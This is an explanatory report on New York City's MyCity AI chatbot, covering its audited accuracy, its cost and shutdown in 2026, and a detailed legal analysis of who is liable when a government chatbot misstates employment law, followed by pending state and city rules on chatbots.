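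OTI also left out responses it had classed as "Room for Improvement", a category that could easily include a partly correct answer about the law. The auditors doubted the records because OTI's August report listed no inconsistent responses, while they had found some with little difficulty.

Both percentages rest on OTI's own marking. Neither side explained how staff decided that an answer was accurate, or whether anyone with legal training had checked. The auditors corrected the arithmetic but did not re-mark a sample of answers. Even if OTI's marking was sound, 95 percent accuracy would mean about 110 inaccurate answers among the summer's 2,200 questions, and 84.8 percent would mean more than 330. Some of those would have been harmless refusals, such as declining to name the mayor, but the figures do not separate these from false statements that an employer may fire someone.

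### The shutdown and the cost

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor two days after the audit came out. At a press conference in January 2026 about the city's $12 billion budget gap, reporters pressed him on what he might cut, and he named the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had been costing "around half a million dollars", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). "Unusable" was an overstatement, since most answers were marked accurate even by the auditors' calculation.

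The saving of half a million dollars was about 0.004 percent of the $12 billion gap. Mamdani admitted that it would not close the gap, but presented the chatbot as an example of careless spending. His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said that a member of his transition team had read the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. The 2024 reporting therefore contributed to the closure nearly two years later, through the search for budget savings.

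The chatbot's total cost is still unclear. The Markup reported that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, but could not establish the cost of maintaining it. Mamdani gave a similar figure but did not specify whether it was a yearly cost or a total. Fraser had told the Council that OTI staff maintained the chatbot and that the city paid for licenses, so the total would have to include both.

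The records for MyCity as a whole were not much clearer. At the 2024 hearing, OTI could not give a detailed breakdown of more than $60 million in commitments, according to New York City Council's *Chair Jennifer Gutiérrez Leads Key Oversight Hearing on MyCity Portal* (2024). The Council counted 97 contracts, while Vikram's summary of the same hearing gives 67. By October 2025, spending on MyCity had passed $100 million, and the reported cost of building the chatbot was about 0.6 percent of that.

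By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down. A notice on its page said the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to NYC.gov. Adams had defended the chatbot as a pilot that would become an excellent product, but OTI officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move it out of beta.

### AI search in the 311 app

The city has since added an AI feature called "Smart Search" to the 311 phone app. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (2026), Tim Donnelly, a journalist at the local news site The New York Groove, describes trying it after a foul smell woke his building one night and firefighters blamed a sewer backup. The app sent him straight to the AI search, and he saw no other option. He typed "sewer backup", but the search failed to find the right answer.

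One failed search doesn't show how accurate a search tool is, and a tool that sends someone to the wrong form usually does less harm than a chatbot that misstates the law. But a sewer backup is a routine 311 complaint, and Donnelly had described it in plain words.

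## Who is answerable when a government chatbot misstates the law

Suppose a restaurant owner asked the MyCity chatbot in March 2024 whether she could take a cut of her workers' tips, and it said yes. She then took $50 a week from each of four waiters for 40 weeks, $8,000 in all, although state law prohibited this the whole time. The waiters now want their money back, and she thinks someone else should pay it.

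Nobody is publicly known to have lost money by acting on one of the chatbot's wrong answers, and no lawsuit over them has come to light. This is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. A waiter who lost tips because of a wrong answer would blame the restaurant, without ever hearing of the chatbot. Since the city said it deleted questions within 30 days, an owner who kept no copy would struggle to prove what she had read.

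### What the owner owes the waiters

The chatbot's answer does not reduce the tips she owes. They belong to the waiters under state law, and the city cannot give them away. Workers can claim up to six years of unpaid wages under section 198 of the state Labor Law, with interest and lawyers' fees. A court also adds "liquidated damages", an extra sum equal to what the employer withheld, unless she proves she had a good-faith basis for thinking she was obeying the law.

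At the state's usual 9 percent interest, for two years, her bill before lawyers' fees would be:

| | Good faith proved | Good faith not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Interest | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Liquidated damages | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total | $9,440 | $17,440 |

The chatbot's answer could therefore save her $8,000, if a court accepted it as grounds for good faith. In her favor, she asked the right question on the city's own website. But courts generally expect an employer to take active steps to find out what the law requires, and asking an experimental tool one question is a small step. If she had opened the page the chatbot linked to, she would have found nothing about employers taking tips.

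Federal law also forbids employers to keep workers' tips. For claims over minimum wages and overtime, it gives employers a complete defence if they relied in good faith on a written ruling by the head of the federal Wage and Hour Division. Even for those claims, advice from a city website would not qualify, because the defence covers only reliance on that official.

### Whether the advice is a defence to a crime

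Some wage violations are crimes in New York, although a prosecution on these facts seems unlikely. Under section 15.20 of the state Penal Law, a mistake about the law is no defence unless it rests on "an official statement of the law". That statement can be in a statute, an administrative order or permission, a court decision, or an interpretation "officially made or issued" by a public servant or agency responsible for administering, enforcing or interpreting the law. A chatbot's answer could qualify only as an interpretation.

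New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, read the section strictly in *People v. Marrero* (1987). A federal prison guard had carried a pistol, believing that a statute exempted him. His reading was plausible enough for the trial judge to dismiss the charge, but the Court of Appeals ruled against him four to three. The restaurant owner is in a better position because the government gave her the wrong information.

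Her defence would still probably fail, because the answer didn't come from the state Department of Labor, which enforces the tip rule. OTI ran the chatbot, and SBS supplied its business pages. A court could reject the defence on that ground without deciding whether a chatbot can make an official statement.

Who is answerable for the chatbot's misstatements seems to be an open question. An agency can inform people through a leaflet or a recorded phone message without an official speaking to each person who relies on it. The city also chose the chatbot's model and the pages it drew on, and put it on a government website. But somebody approves the wording of a leaflet, whereas no official had approved or even seen the chatbot's sentence about tips before the business owner read it.

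She might also appeal to the Constitution. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the chair of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then convicted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the state had punished people for doing what its own officials said they could do. The owner would have to persuade a court that the chatbot counted as such an official and that trusting it was reasonable.

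### Holding the city to its answer

Estoppel is a legal rule that can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on. Courts rarely apply it to governments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder on a disability pension asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff gave him an outdated rule. He took extra work driving a school bus and lost six months of his pension, $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorize payments from the federal Treasury, and an employee's bad advice cannot create an exception.

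That case concerned federal money, but New York's courts are also strict. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had given a developer a permit for a 31-story building on a site where the zoning allowed only 19 stories. It revoked the permit for the extra floors after construction had begun. The Court of Appeals let the city enforce the limit, partly because a reasonably careful developer would have discovered it. The top 12 stories later came down. New York courts leave room for exceptional cases, but a chatbot's reply is unlikely to bind the city when a signed building permit did not.

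Estoppel would not solve the owner's main problem anyway, because the waiters are the ones claiming the tips, and they never told her she could have them. It would be more useful to an owner whom the city fined, for instance for refusing cash after the chatbot said that was allowed. Even without a court order, the city could choose not to collect such a fine.

### Suing the city for the loss

The owner could instead argue that the city was negligent and should pay for her loss. *McLean v. City of New York* (2009) is the main obstacle. In that case, a baby suffered brain damage at a home day care that the city had registered despite earlier complaints, and the Court of Appeals held that the city was not liable. Under the court's test, a city cannot be liable for a discretionary act, in which officials exercise judgment. It can be liable for a "ministerial" act, in which they apply a fixed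 rule, but only if it owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public.

Such a duty can arise in three ways:

- The city breaks a statutory duty meant to protect a particular class of people.
- It voluntarily takes on a duty to someone, who justifiably relies on it.
- It takes control of a situation in the face of a known and dangerous safety violation.

The owner would have to argue that the city took on a duty to her. Courts look for a promise or action by which the city assumed that duty, knowledge that failing in it could cause harm, direct contact with the injured person, and justified reliance. She has an argument on each. Officials had promised trustworthy information to help owners avoid fines, and she received a reply to her own question rather than just reading a public page. The city would answer that it had offered general information to everyone and taken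 on no duty to her, and that launching and adjusting the chatbot were matters of judgment. The second argument is weaker when applied to the chatbot's answer, because whether an employer may take tips has a fixed answer that requires no judgment.

She would probably lose, though this is less certain than it is for the estoppel claim. Even if she won, the $8,000 in tips would not count as a loss, because it was never hers. She could claim at most the liquidated damages, the fees and perhaps some interest. Anyone suing a city in New York State for negligence must also generally notify it within 90 days, and she might not learn of the mistake until much later.

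### Why Air Canada had to pay

Air Canada lost the dispute that Commissioner Kim mentioned. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

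The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

The ruling does not bind New York courts, or even other Canadian ones, and the two situations differ. Moffatt was a customer, so the airline owed him a duty of care without any special test for governments. The chatbot had also misstated the airline's own policy, and the airline paid for the error. If the city's answer about tips had to be honored in the same way, waiters would lose the money.

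### What a disclaimer changes

The city's warnings would affect these disputes differently.

| Dispute | Probable effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Waiters claim their tips from the owner | None; they never saw it |
| Waiters claim liquidated damages | Weakens her claim of good faith |
| The state prosecutes her | Makes the answer harder to call official |
| She asks a court to hold the city to its answer | Little; the claim would probably fail anyway |
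| She sues the city for negligence | Weakens her claim to have relied on it justifiably |
| A customer sues a company | Depends on its wording and prominence |

The date of a business owner's question therefore matters, because the city first told visitors in April 2024 not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice. An owner who asked after that would have a much weaker case, unless she had also asked the chatbot whether she could use it for professional advice and kept a record of its "yes" answer.

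A disclaimer also shifts the risk to the person least able to judge it.

### The vendors

The owner had no contract with Microsoft or with the firms that set up the chatbot. New York courts usually allow a claim for careless information only where the two sides have a contract or a relationship close to one. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable to every lender who might read their audit, for fear of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Anyone with a browser could use the chatbot, so her claim would probably fail for the same reason.

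The city might have a claim against its vendors, depending on what they had promised about accuracy. But its master agreement with Microsoft is not public, as Brennan of the AI Now Institute told the Council in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft agreed to indemnify the city (cover its losses) or the city agreed to indemnify Microsoft. Brennan urged agencies not to indemnify vendors for bad outcomes, and not to buy systems shielded by trade secrecy from independent testing and public review.

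A vendor with an indemnity has less reason to prevent errors, because the taxpayer pays for them. The case against secrecy is also strong, although Brennan's main example is shaky. She said Microsoft had called the training data "proprietary to the vendor" when the city asked about it. The phrase comes from OTI's own filing, which does not show that the city asked. An investigator trying to explain the tip answer would also need the chatbot's instructions and search records more than the model's training data. The city could have insisted on the right to publish the instructions and search records.

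Brennan also warned that outsourcing opens a gap in constitutional law, since citizens can sue a government for violating their rights but generally not a private company. The gap matters for systems that decide who gets benefits, but closing it would not help the restaurant owner, whose complaint is about bad information.

### Who should bear the risk

Before ChatGPT was released, the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined a similar government tool in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). The US tax agency's online Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers questions and then gives an answer. Blank and Osofsky found that its answers sometimes departed from the law, either for or against the taxpayer, because it presented complicated rules as simple ones, which they call "simplexity". They are concerned partly about fairness, because a wealthy taxpayer can buy a professional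 opinion that helps protect against penalties, while someone who relies on the government's free tool may get no such protection.

They later wrote the research report behind a 2022 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference advised agencies to keep automated guidance current, explain its limits, let users save a record of it and give them a way to reach a person. It also asked agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should protect users from penalties. The advice is non-binding and addressed to federal agencies, but a saved record and a clear rule on penalties would have helped the New York owner a good deal.

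The usual objection to liability is that it would leave the public with less information. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority in *Richmond* that if governments had to pay for wrong advice, they would give less advice, and people who could not afford private advice would suffer most. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, made a similar argument for the US Chamber of Commerce against two bills before the City Council, saying that private lawsuits and whistleblower bounties could encourage speculative claims and raise costs without making AI safer. However, those bills mainly target private firms.

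Kennedy's argument is strongest when applied to a clerk who answers the phone. A clerk's mistake usually reaches one person, and fear of lawsuits might well stop clerks from saying anything useful. A chatbot can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks, and the city can test it on the obvious questions before launch. Some deterrence would be welcome for chatbots, since it would discourage risky launches without discouraging the city from publishing ordinary web pages.

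Protection from penalties is a sensible compromise, but who bears the cost depends on who would have received the penalty. The city bears the cost of its own error if it waives its fine for an owner who followed its advice, but if a court waives liquidated damages, the waiters lose money the law would otherwise have given them. A fairer arrangement would let the waiters keep their full claim and have the city reimburse the owner for the liquidated damages, perhaps up to a limit. New York has no such scheme for chatbot errors.

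### The state bill and the city's customer service rule

A New York State Senate bill, S7263, would bar organizations from letting their chatbots give substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice of law or certain other professions if a person gave it. It would also let users sue for harm, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* PYMNTS reported that telling users they are talking to an AI would not free the chatbot's owner from liability. Even if the bill covered city agencies, a court would have to decide whether a general answer about tips was legal advice or only legal information.

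The bill passed a committee on 25 February 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026), and later reached the Senate floor. Lawmakers adjourned in June. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) lists companion chatbots, AI-generated content, pricing and employment among the targets of the measures they passed. Professional advice is not on that list, so the legislature probably did not pass the bill.

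The city proposed a rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and offer them a way to reach a person. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* explains that a company would commit a deceptive trade practice if it promised help but repeatedly and unreasonably gave erroneous answers. Companies would also have to count how many customers came back within 72 hours. This count is a useful sign of failed answers, and the city never published it for its own chatbot.

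The rule would almost certainly not have covered the MyCity chatbot. It rests on the New York City Administrative Code's *Consumer Protection Law*, which prohibits deception in the sale, lease, rental or loan of goods and services used mainly for personal, household or family purposes. The chatbot was free, and the restaurant owner was asking about her business. From March 2025 the chatbot also answered residents' questions about city services, but the city was not selling or lending them anything. The best argument for coverage is that the city was making a service available to these residents, and the law defines "merchant" to include anyone who makes services available to consumers.

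The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which proposed the rule, scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. The city does not appear to have adopted a final version by 5 December. The department had scheduled a hearing on its subscription "click-to-cancel" rule for 8 May, according to Mondaq's *NYC Proposes a Click to Cancel Rule*, and announced the final rule on 10 July, nine weeks later. At that pace, the chatbot rule would be final in late January 2027, although the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has said the timing depends on how many comments arrive.

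### Rules for the city's own AI

The Council has separately passed laws that bind city agencies. At a hearing in October 2024, it considered bills to create an office to oversee the city's algorithms, require rules for responsible use of AI, publish a list of approved tools and report on AI's effects on city employees. OTI objected to the proposed office. When Council Member Gutiérrez asked what happened to agencies that ignored OTI's existing AI principles, OTI's witness, Alex Foard, could not name a specific enforcement mechanism, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024).

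On 25 November 2025, the Council approved a package that creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability and requires standards for the city's use of AI (New York City Council, 2025). The office, due by June 2026, must analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. In summer 2026, City Hall said the budget included six posts for the office but had announced nothing further about its work, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

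State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's follow-up audit, published in September 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns about them. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. The new office could fill several of these gaps. The restaurant owner could report the answer about tips to it, and the answer might then be corrected before another owner read it. However, none of the office's duties described so far includes compensating her or her waiters.
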